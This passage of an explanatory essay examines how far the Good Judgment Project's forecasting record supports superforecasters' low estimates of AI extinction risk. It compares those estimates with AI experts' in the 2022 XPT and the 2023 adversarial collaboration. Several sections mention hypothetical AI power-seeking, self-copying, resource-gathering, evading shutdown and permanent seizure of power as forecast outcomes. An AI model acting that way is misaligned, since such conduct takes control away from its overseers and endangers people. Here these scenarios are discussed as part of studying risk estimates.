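# How much weight the Good Judgment record gives superforecasters' estimates of AI catastrophe risk

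## What did the Good Judgment Project show about superforecasters?

Superforecasters earned the name by being unusually accurate in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015. In 2022, a group of them gave a median probability of 0.38% that artificial intelligence would cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts in the same exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), gave 3%. Whether the superforecasters' record in the earlier tournament is a reason to believe the lower figure depends first on what that tournament measured and whom they were compared with.

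### The tournament and its questions

The tournament was part of Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research branch of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. IARPA set up the competition in response to a National Academy of Sciences report that had pressed the agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*). Five university-based groups recruited forecasters and collected their probabilities, and each group combined them by its own method. The Good Judgment Project (GJP), led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, won. IARPA stopped funding the other four groups after two seasons (*The Superforecasters*, in the magazine Luckbox), and some of their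 forecasters joined the GJP's pool. Over four years the programme drew more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016, *Superforecasting*).

IARPA chose the questions, 100 to 150 a season according to *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016). Examples include whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012, and whether Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt by the end of November 2011. The 199 questions of the first two seasons stayed open for between 2 and 418 days, with an average of 102, as Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, notes that IARPA wanted questions on which a reasonable answer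 would fall between 10% and 90%.

### How ACE scored a forecast

The main measure was the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecaster's overall score is an average over questions and, in ACE, over the days each question stayed open. The ACE papers often use the original form of the rule, which adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no". This doubles the score on a two-way question, to 0.02 and 1.62 in the example, and the scale runs from 0 to 2. All the ACE scores below are on that scale. Spreading probability evenly over the possible answers in the first two seasons would have scored 0.53, and the average participant in the study by Mellers, Stone and colleagues scored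 0.30.

A good Brier score requires calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% occur. A forecaster can be well calibrated just by giving the base rate every time, so the score also rewards resolution, which means moving away from the base rate in the right cases. AUC, short for area under the curve, measures something close to resolution. It is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that did not, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a forecaster could divide every probability by ten and keep the same AUC. It therefore cannot settle a disagreement about the level of a risk.

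The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If AI does not cause extinction by 2100, a forecast of 0.38% will score about 0.00003 and a forecast of 3% will score 0.0018. That difference is tiny compared with the gaps of around 0.1 between superforecasters and other good forecasters in ACE. Someone could be wrong by a factor of eight on every very unlikely event and still finish near the top of such a tournament.

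### How large the advantage was, and whether it lasted

At the end of the first season, the GJP took its 60 best performers, five from each of twelve experimental conditions, and put them into five elite teams of twelve. It selected roughly the top 2% again each year. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues measured the gap between the elite teams and other forecasters in the second season. The table below shows average Brier scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month, grouped by when people made their forecasts during that time.

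| Group, second season | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary teams, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Individuals, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

The superforecasters' error was about a third lower than that of trained teams early on and more than half lower at the end. Superforecasters did about as well in their first week as people working alone did in the last. Some of this advantage came from effort, as superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, while ordinary team members made 1.6. Superforecasters were also better calibrated than trained team members, although every group tended to be overconfident.

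If the first-season leaders had merely been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average on new questions. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found no sign of this in the second season, and the accuracy held up for a second year running (*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, 2015). But the GJP also changed the leaders' working conditions at the same time, so the benefit of elite teammates may have hidden a decline. Kokotajlo's figures for individuals do show some slippage: about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65 across all forecasters.

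Better evidence for skill comes from people outside the elite teams. Mellers, Stone and colleagues left the superforecasters out of their main analysis and studied 743 others. They picked the 100 best and 100 worst on the first 25 questions to close, then tracked both groups on the rest of the 199 questions. The best group stayed ahead by about half a standard deviation for two years. People who did well on one region, question format or duration also tended to do well on the others. The best group presumably contained more people with training and teammates, so individual skill doesn't explain the whole gap, but chance alone could hardly have produced it.

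Luck still affects who wins. The statistician David Aldous simulated a tournament of 300 contestants and 100 questions in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019). Each contestant's forecasts missed the true probabilities by a fixed typical amount, ranging from zero for the best contestant to 30 percentage points for the worst. The most likely winner ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the best never won. Nearly perfect forecasters give nearly the same answers, so they get nearly the same score. A few of the many less accurate forecasters happen to err in the direction events take, and they outscore the nearly perfect ones. When Aldous made the whole field less accurate, ability mattered more, but the winners still didn't reliably come from the top few.

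The simulation assumes that contestants err independently. Aldous calls this unrealistic, since people who read the same news tend to make the same mistakes. The simulation also covers only one tournament, and good luck one year doesn't make a forecaster more accurate the next. The reasonable conclusion is that luck decided some of the places in the top 2%, but that the group as a whole had real skill. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, a study of two seasons of geopolitical forecasting, found that accurate forecasters tend to remain accurate.

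### Talent, training, teams and algorithms

The GJP's victory is a different thing from the superforecasters' accuracy, and people often run the two together. The project's best combined forecasts beat the simple average of its own control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%, as Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments*. They trace the lead to several sources:

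- Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for roughly 10% of the advantage over other research programmes.
- Training against common errors of judgment gave about a 10% advantage over no training.
- Teams and prediction markets, in which people trade on outcomes, gave roughly another 10% over working alone.
- Statistical aggregation added 35% over a plain average of the forecasts.

These percentages have different baselines, so they cannot be added together. The training figure has held up well. Chang and colleagues found that a training module lasting less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% across the four seasons. The aggregation method gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with better records, then "extremized" the result by moving the pooled probability closer to 0 or 1.

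Selecting elite forecasters brought a considerable further gain in accuracy. The advantage of elite over sub-elite crowds was substantially larger than the difference between prediction markets and polls of forecasters, according to *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016). It is harder to say how much of that advantage came from native talent. Among the 743 ordinary forecasters, working in a team correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.30) than intelligence or political knowledge did (0.22 each). Mellers and colleagues describe superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created".

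A median of superforecasters' answers, such as the 0.38%, does not use the GJP's tuned algorithm. This may make little difference to its accuracy, because Luis Enrique Urtubey De Césaris and Marc Koehler, of the company Good Judgment, say that such algorithms have generally done little to improve superforecasters' accuracy. They were responding to a dispute over the most famous number in the record.

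### Did superforecasters beat analysts with secret information?

The popular claim is that superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts who could read classified material. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), a paper on Good Judgment's website, gives the figure as "over 30%". Members of the original project also made the claim in *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017), citing a study by IARPA's programme manager, Seth Goldstein, with three co-authors.

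Goldstein's team compared a range of GJP methods with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market with participants from across the agencies, on 139 questions from the third season, autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The best GJP method scored 0.15 against the market's 0.23, an error 34.7% lower. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research re-examined this comparison in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) and found that it does not support the popular version of the result.

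The winning entry combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary GJP volunteers, with a few dozen superforecasters among them, and weighted and extremized their answers. The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market, which Leech and Yagudin argue is a weaker way of pooling opinion when trading is thin. When Goldstein's team compared the analysts' market with a market of GJP volunteers, the two were about equally accurate. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably less accurate than the analysts' market. Goldstein's team also picked the winning method after seeing the results, though several other GJP methods came within 2% of it.

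It is also unclear how much the market's forecasts reflected expertise. Christian Ruhl, co-author of a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, pointed out in a comment on the Arb post that analysts specialise and that outsiders don't know whether they bet only on their own subjects. For example, an expert on the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the rouble.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler agree that no strict like-for-like comparison exists, but they offer an indirect one. In the fourth season, a prediction market made up only of superforecasters did about as well as the algorithm that had beaten the analysts' market in the third. This comparison spans different years and questions, and the lack of a statistically significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equal. But the comparison still makes some superforecaster advantage over the analysts' market plausible. The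 two cannot explain where the original figure came from either. The Washington Post columnist David Ignatius published it in November 2013, when fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's questions had closed.

So the 30% is a real result about a method of combining forecasts, but it is weak evidence on whether talented generalists know better than specialists. Direct evidence is scarce. Leech and Yagudin found only one study, unpublished, that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. A later review, IFP's *Can policymakers trust forecasters?*, rates the top forecasters as slightly better than domain experts. Leech and Yagudin also suspect, with only 40% confidence, that expertise may help more in complex fields such as machine learning.

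### What ACE did not ask

None of the 199 questions in the first two seasons stayed open for much more than a year, while a forecast made in 2022 about 2100 covers 78 years. Geopolitical forecasts become less accurate even over a few years. The questions were about politics and economics, and the published examples concern elections, missile tests, credit ratings and border clashes, not the pace of any technology.

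Most of these events, unlike human extinction, also had precedents that forecasters could count to get a starting estimate. When asked whether a clash in the South or East China Sea would kill someone before the end of 2011, the best forecasters started at about 20%, because such deaths had occurred in about that share of past four-month periods.

IARPA aimed for questions with probabilities between 10% and 90%, so ACE largely didn't test whether forecasters could tell a 0.38% chance from a 3% chance. Such a test would require many separate, very unlikely events. Even with 100 events that each had a 3% chance of happening, there would be about a 5% chance that none happened, and a forecaster who said 0.38% would then look right by luck.

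## What did superforecasters and AI experts predict, and why did they disagree?

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Tetlock, ran the XPT from June to October 2022. Before then, nobody had published forecasts by superforecasters with money at stake on whether AI would cause human extinction.

### The tournament and its AI forecasts

The XPT's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the institute's posts swap the two numbers, but the response counts fit this version. The experts worked on AI, biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on risks to humanity in general. They ranged from well-published AI researchers to graduate students and think-tank staff, and only some of them count as AI experts.

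Over four stages, participants made forecasts on up to 59 questions, discussed them in teams that mixed the two groups, revised them and wrote up the reasons on each side. The institute rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve soon. On questions running past 2030, it rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for persuasive written arguments.

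For AI, participants estimated the chance of a catastrophe (the death of more than 10% of humans within five years) and of extinction, which included a fall in the world population to below 5,000. These were the medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
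| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In relative terms, the groups disagreed most about the near future. The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only about eight times for 2100. Their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was between five and six times as high, so most of the gap in the 2100 extinction estimates comes from disagreement about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, rather than whether a catastrophe would kill everyone.

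The medians also depend on who is counted. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and 21 AI experts answered a survey, and their median tournament forecasts for extinction by 2100 were 0.225% and 2%, respectively. With so few AI experts, a few different recruits could have noticeably changed the experts' 3% median.

The superforecasters considered AI an important risk even though they gave it a low probability of causing catastrophe. They thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was more likely than an AI catastrophe (4% versus 2.13%), but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

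### The arguments each side wrote down

Each team summarised its members' arguments. Members with low estimates doubted that existing methods would lead to AI as capable as people, and pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been too optimistic before. They also expected governments to regulate dangerous systems and keep them away from critical infrastructure. Their most common argument against extinction was that killing all but 5,000 people is extremely hard. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in uncontacted tribes. An AI fighting humanity for control would have little reason to hunt down people who posed no threat.

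Those with high estimates pointed to the speed of recent progress and the growth in computing power. They expected people to hand over control of important systems because doing so would be efficient, and thought there might be only a few chances to get an AI's goals right. They discussed several ways AI could cause mass death, including engineered pathogens, self-replicating nanomachines and nuclear war. Their opponents answered that designing a pathogen takes laboratory work as well as intelligence, and that AI might also speed up vaccine development.

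Few people changed their minds over months of discussion, even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. If the groups had disagreed only because one had information the other lacked, sharing it should have brought them closer together.

### Were the experts unusually worried to begin with?

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. Many people in that movement regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quoted these figures from the tournament report. The 42% includes experts on nuclear weapons and disease, so it isn't the share among AI experts alone. Another commenter pointed to the dropout rates, 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suggested that the experts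 who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

The 3% therefore can't be taken as the opinion of AI researchers in general. But recruitment from circles worried about AI doesn't explain the whole pattern. The domain experts' median for extinction from nuclear war was 0.55%, which is 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074% and almost the same ratio as for AI. The experts' median was also well above the 0.1% that the philosopher Toby Ord, a prominent effective altruist, had given for existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the following century. People who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others. Some of the gap on AI therefore seems to reflect a general difference in how the two groups think about extreme events.

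Anchoring, the pull of a number that someone has just seen, is another possible explanation. The background material for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. The institute had seen a strong effect of this kind in a separate survey of the public. The median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the institute asked for odds instead of a percentage and gave different examples of probabilities.

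However, the superforecasters saw the same list and gave estimates far below those on it, so anchoring can explain the gap only if it affected the experts much more. One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, guessed that anchoring would affect both groups less than the public, since most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The anchors may also have lowered some estimates. One participant, who put the risk of AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others had treated Ord's 10% as the extreme position and hadn't wanted to go above it.

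### Did the superforecasters know enough about AI?

Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others, thought many of them knew too little about it. He wrote that they suspected "that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype" that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. One person found it mysterious how an AI could understand causality, and McCluskey made headway by pointing them to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject. He guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact was due to different views of how powerful it would become this century.

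This is a serious objection to the 0.38% estimate, but McCluskey was hardly more impressed by the experts. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise and saw little sign that either group knew much that he didn't. Another participant made the opposite complaint, that most of those worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning.

Participants also put in uneven effort. One person whom the organisers apparently counted as a superforecaster denied being one, and said that only about a third of the team joined the discussion. Another recalled forecasters who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. A few absurd answers like these usually have little effect on a median, but half a group giving a question only ten minutes' thought can distort it. McCluskey also thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions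 instead of concentrating on a few central disagreements about AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal paper on the tournament, attribute more of the disagreement to the people who were most worried. Strong believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range AI forecasts would be. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already believed, and did so more freely when no outcome would soon prove them wrong.

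The finding fits that account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which someone who expects AI to become dangerous in 2060 makes ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The lack of feedback leaves very low long-range forecasts uncorrected, just as it does very high ones. The worried participants misjudged the other forecasters' opinions, which suggests that they spent a lot of time among people who agreed with them, but doesn't show that they misjudged AI.

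### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute tested some of these explanations in a follow-up project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had argued their case well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded the project, recommended many of them.

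The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31. Sceptics read essays making the case for concern and could question specialists from the AI company DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's position.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, rather than to anything a sceptic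 had told them.

By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side would have, so the sceptics probably weren't sceptical merely because nobody had explained the case to them. But as commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out, these sceptics had already taken part in the XPT without being persuaded, so their resistance is weaker evidence than that of randomly chosen superforecasters would be. For the same reason, the 0.12% estimate is not an improved version of the 0.38% estimate.

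### What would have changed their minds

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 events by 2030 that might shift people's estimates, and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. The table shows six of them. Each pair of figures is a group's median probability that the event would happen, then its median probability of existential catastrophe if it did. The groups' starting medians for existential catastrophe were 0.10% for sceptics and 25% for the concerned.

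| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5%, then 1% | 30%, then 28% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20%, then 0.75% | 40%, then 25% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1%, then 1% | 25%, then 25% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3%, then 0.10% | 20%, then 6% |
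| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5%, then 0.10% | 5%, then 2% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2%, then 0.20% | 11.5%, then 40% |

A theoretical solution to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, would remove most of the concerned group's worry but would not change the median sceptic's estimate. The sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour and doubted many-step arguments that lacked evidence.

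Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by how much the answer should shift a person's estimate, weighted by how likely each answer was. Apart from one question about economic growth up to 2070, each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would not change their estimates at all if alignment researchers became less worried. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whom to believe, and the Good Judgment record is one of the few pieces of evidence that bears on that.

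The question about evaluators did the most to bring the groups together, but it was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Most of that would come from concerned participants becoming slightly less worried if evaluators found nothing. Expected shifts are small partly because a consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%.

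### Where the two groups came closer

The groups agreed that AI would become very powerful. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics thought that robotics would lag behind, that some important tasks would still need people, and that society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems widely.

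The sceptics and the concerned group came much closer on a broader set of harms: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The sceptics gave these a 30% chance over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave them 40%. The concerned group put most of that risk before 2100 (35%, against the sceptics' 7.6%), while the sceptics put more of it later, with 12% for the following century and 20% for the eight centuries after that. No one's forecasts for the year 3000 deserve much trust. The figures up to 2100 are more useful, and the concerned group's estimate for that period was less than five times the sceptics', compared with more than 160 times for existential catastrophe.

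The difficulty of killing everyone explains only some of this. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 1% and 32%. Counting deaths also misses some of what people fear from AI. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the project's definition captured only about a quarter of the existential risk from an AI takeover, since AI could seize power permanently and leave many people alive. The XPT's extinction figures also leave out such outcomes.

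### Forecasters who gave higher estimates

Reports of what "superforecasters think" describe a median, but individual estimates vary widely. Even among the 11 sceptics, final estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2%. Another group of superforecasters gave a higher figure when the company Good Judgment asked them to review a report by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith had divided the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

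| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 25% |
| This leaves humanity disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
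| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps and far less worried about the last three. They expected powerful AI that would be hard to make safe, but they also expected people to stop it. Multiplying their six estimates gives about 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. A group's estimates for separate steps need not multiply to its overall estimate, but the mismatch shows how much a very low estimate can depend on how the question is asked.

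The reviewers' 1% estimate is two to three times the XPT median. It has an earlier deadline but covers a broader outcome, since it includes a permanent loss of control even if people survive. If human-level AI arrives by 2070, they put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 at 6%.

Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with an excellent record in public competitions, has also given higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. A commenter on the XPT announcement cited this example, along with the forecasting site Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, but admitted that the sample was tiny and that shared social circles might explain the higher estimates. Still, the example shows that forecasters with strong records can give high estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk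 forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation in the XPT between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the reviewers. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters' numbers on long-range questions, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people considering the risk lower than he did. The last reason is sound as long as the reviewers were no more sceptical than he had expected, because moving further would count the same disagreement twice. The first reason is weaker on its own, because if the reviewers dispute Carlsmith's judgement of the arguments, the fact that he found their replies unconvincing doesn't show who is right.

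### What the choice of weight changes

Someone who partly trusts both groups can combine their answers. One common method converts each probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), takes a weighted average and converts the result back. This treats a move from 0.1% to 0.2% as about as large as one from 1% to 2%, which suits small risks better than a plain average does. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the probabilities from pairs of forecasters this way, using the geometric mean of their odds.

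The superforecasters' 0.38% is about −5.57 in log-odds, and the experts' 3% is about −3.48. Their equally weighted average is −4.52, or a probability of about 1.1%. Putting four-fifths of the weight on the superforecasters gives 0.6%, and four-fifths on the experts gives 2.0%.

So even strongly favouring one group over the other changes the combined estimate by a factor of only about three and a half. That could matter a good deal when comparing AI with other dangers, but some of the sceptics thought it should make little difference to policy. One wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, since both risks were far too high.

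## Does short-range skill carry over to distant and unprecedented events?

The Good Judgment record supports the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate only if skill at forecasting politics and economics a few months ahead carries over to questions about the rest of the century.

### The argument for transfer

Superforecasters' strengths are mostly general habits, such as looking up how often similar things have happened, revising forecasts when news arrives and taking opposing arguments seriously. In ACE, these habits worked across more subjects than any one person could have specialised in, and people who did well on questions about one region tended to do well on others. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the XPT's AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, says superforecasters may also be less prone to groupthink than domain experts. That would matter if many of the experts came from circles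 already worried about AI.

Giving the record no weight would also be odd, because it would mean being certain that nothing about good judgement carries over to longer-range forecasts or different subjects. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point against people who think long-range forecasting is hopeless.

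But some of these habits probably transfer better than others. Frequent updating helps when news keeps arriving before a question closes, whereas XPT participants made their last changes in October 2022. Base rates help when there are past cases to count. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) expected that the best performers in tournaments on existential risk would be good short-range updaters rather than "long-view visionaries". They also noted that a century of research has shown that it is hard to make training in one subject carry over to another. That research concerns training, so it is weaker evidence about whether native talent carries over.

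### Accuracy over longer horizons

The best evidence from ACE itself is a chart in the GJP's unpublished fourth-year report. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, which Luke Muehlhauser wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2019, reproduces the chart, which plots AUC against the time left before a question closed. About 375 days ahead, ordinary forecasters did little better than guessing, while superforecasters did substantially better and were roughly as accurate as they were 125 days ahead. Muehlhauser thought this was compatible with a slow decline over longer periods, but stressed that nobody could know.

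The chart covers about a year, and most GJP forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. Its shape also depends on the questions. Questions about whether something will happen by a certain date usually get easier as the date approaches, because there is less time left for it to happen. The chart would be flat if the questions were all about coin tosses, where forecasters would show no skill at any horizon, or all about whether the sun will still exist, where they would be nearly certain at every horizon.

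Muehlhauser looked for old forecasts that have since come due and found that they offer little evidence about accuracy over longer horizons. Many were too vague to score, such as a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Others were precise but hard to check. For example, a 1980 forecast gave the number of cities that would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available sources had figures only for other years.

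Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so a miss could have been a confident error or a reasonable gamble. Few collections of forecasts could be compared with a simple baseline, such as extending the trend, so it is hard to tell whether the forecasters were skilled or the questions were easy. Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate, since the organisers of even the best-known exercises apparently never checked the results. Studies were seldom designed to show why one method did better than another. Muehlhauser was also unsure how much any of this evidence applied to his foundation's questions, some of which concerned events that had never happened.

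### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues had better data, from forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 as a sideline to an earlier project. He had asked specialists and other highly educated professionals for probabilities over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of those periods ended in 2022.

One set of questions asked whether each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test explosion. Another set, which Tetlock used only in 1997, asked about 40 possible secessions and border changes. The table compares specialists in each topic with the other participants. The AUC figures come from *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by the same researchers to three commentators. The Brier scores use the 0-to-1 scale.

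| Topic | Group | AUC, 5 years | AUC, 25 years | Brier score, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | Specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear proliferation | Generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Border changes | Specialists | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Border changes | Generalists | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

These are good scores. A forecaster who knew in advance how common each kind of event would be, and gave that rate every time, would have scored 0.10 on proliferation and 0.17 on borders over 25 years. The specialists gave the three countries that went nuclear (India, Pakistan and North Korea) average probabilities of 71 to 75%, while the generalists gave them 51 to 54%. The specialists' advantage on proliferation also grew with time, but they had none on borders, where both groups' accuracy fell much faster.

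Tetlock and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. Only 4 of the 13 participants in 1988 specialised in proliferation. In 1997, 11 of the 34 did, and 9 specialised in border disputes. Participants classified their own expertise and spent about a minute on each country. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they attribute any predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

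Participants gave probabilities in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round anything closer to zero than to 10% down to zero. Both 0.38% and 3% would have become zero, so the study could not show whether anyone can tell such small risks apart.

Its generalists weren't superforecasters either, since nobody had selected them for accuracy. The proliferation specialists' Brier score, averaged over the three periods, was about 40% lower than the generalists'. Tetlock and colleagues put the gain from selecting superforecasters at 25 to 40% on short-range questions. If that gain held over 25 years, superforecasters might have come close to the specialists, but no one has tested this.

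Tetlock and colleagues also extended the accuracy trends beyond 25 years. After slightly more than 50 years, both groups' forecasts about borders would be no more accurate than answering 50% every time. The proliferation specialists would still do much better than that after a century. A curve through only three points in time is a weak basis for either projection, but the contrast suggests that the subject matters at least as much as the horizon.

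### When does expertise help?

The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, attributed the contrast to what he called causal regularity, or how reliably the same causes lead to the same result. As Tetlock and colleagues describe it, expertise helps most in a middle range, because outsiders can also predict very regular processes and nobody can predict very irregular ones. Nuclear proliferation falls in that range. A country needs the technical means and a reason to want the bomb, and sanctions or allies may hold it back. Border changes are less regular because they happen for many different local reasons. Treisman also pointed out that a longer horizon can sometimes make prediction easier, as with the effect of economic development on democracy.

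Paul Poast's *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* offers a different explanation. Proliferation is a technical subject, so a well-informed outsider will probably miss something important, such as how hard it is to build a bomb. Border disputes are easier for outsiders to understand. Because the study compares only two topics, it can't distinguish this explanation from Treisman's.

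AI has something in common with both topics. What AI systems can do depends on computing power, data and algorithms, and specialists can learn how from frequent results. On either explanation, specialists should have some advantage in forecasting AI's capabilities, provided they specialize in the technology itself. But the study gives no general reason to side with the more worried group, since generalists overestimated the risk of proliferation more than specialists did.

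Whether powerful AI would lead to mass death looks more like the border questions. The answer depends on what companies, governments and the AI systems themselves do, and the deaths could come about in many ways. AI experts have no past AI catastrophe to study, whereas proliferation specialists in 1988 could study several countries that had already built nuclear weapons. Much of the disagreement is also about this part of the question, as the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report showed. Technical expertise probably helps less here, and the border results give no more reason for confidence in generalists.

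### How little a quiet record shows

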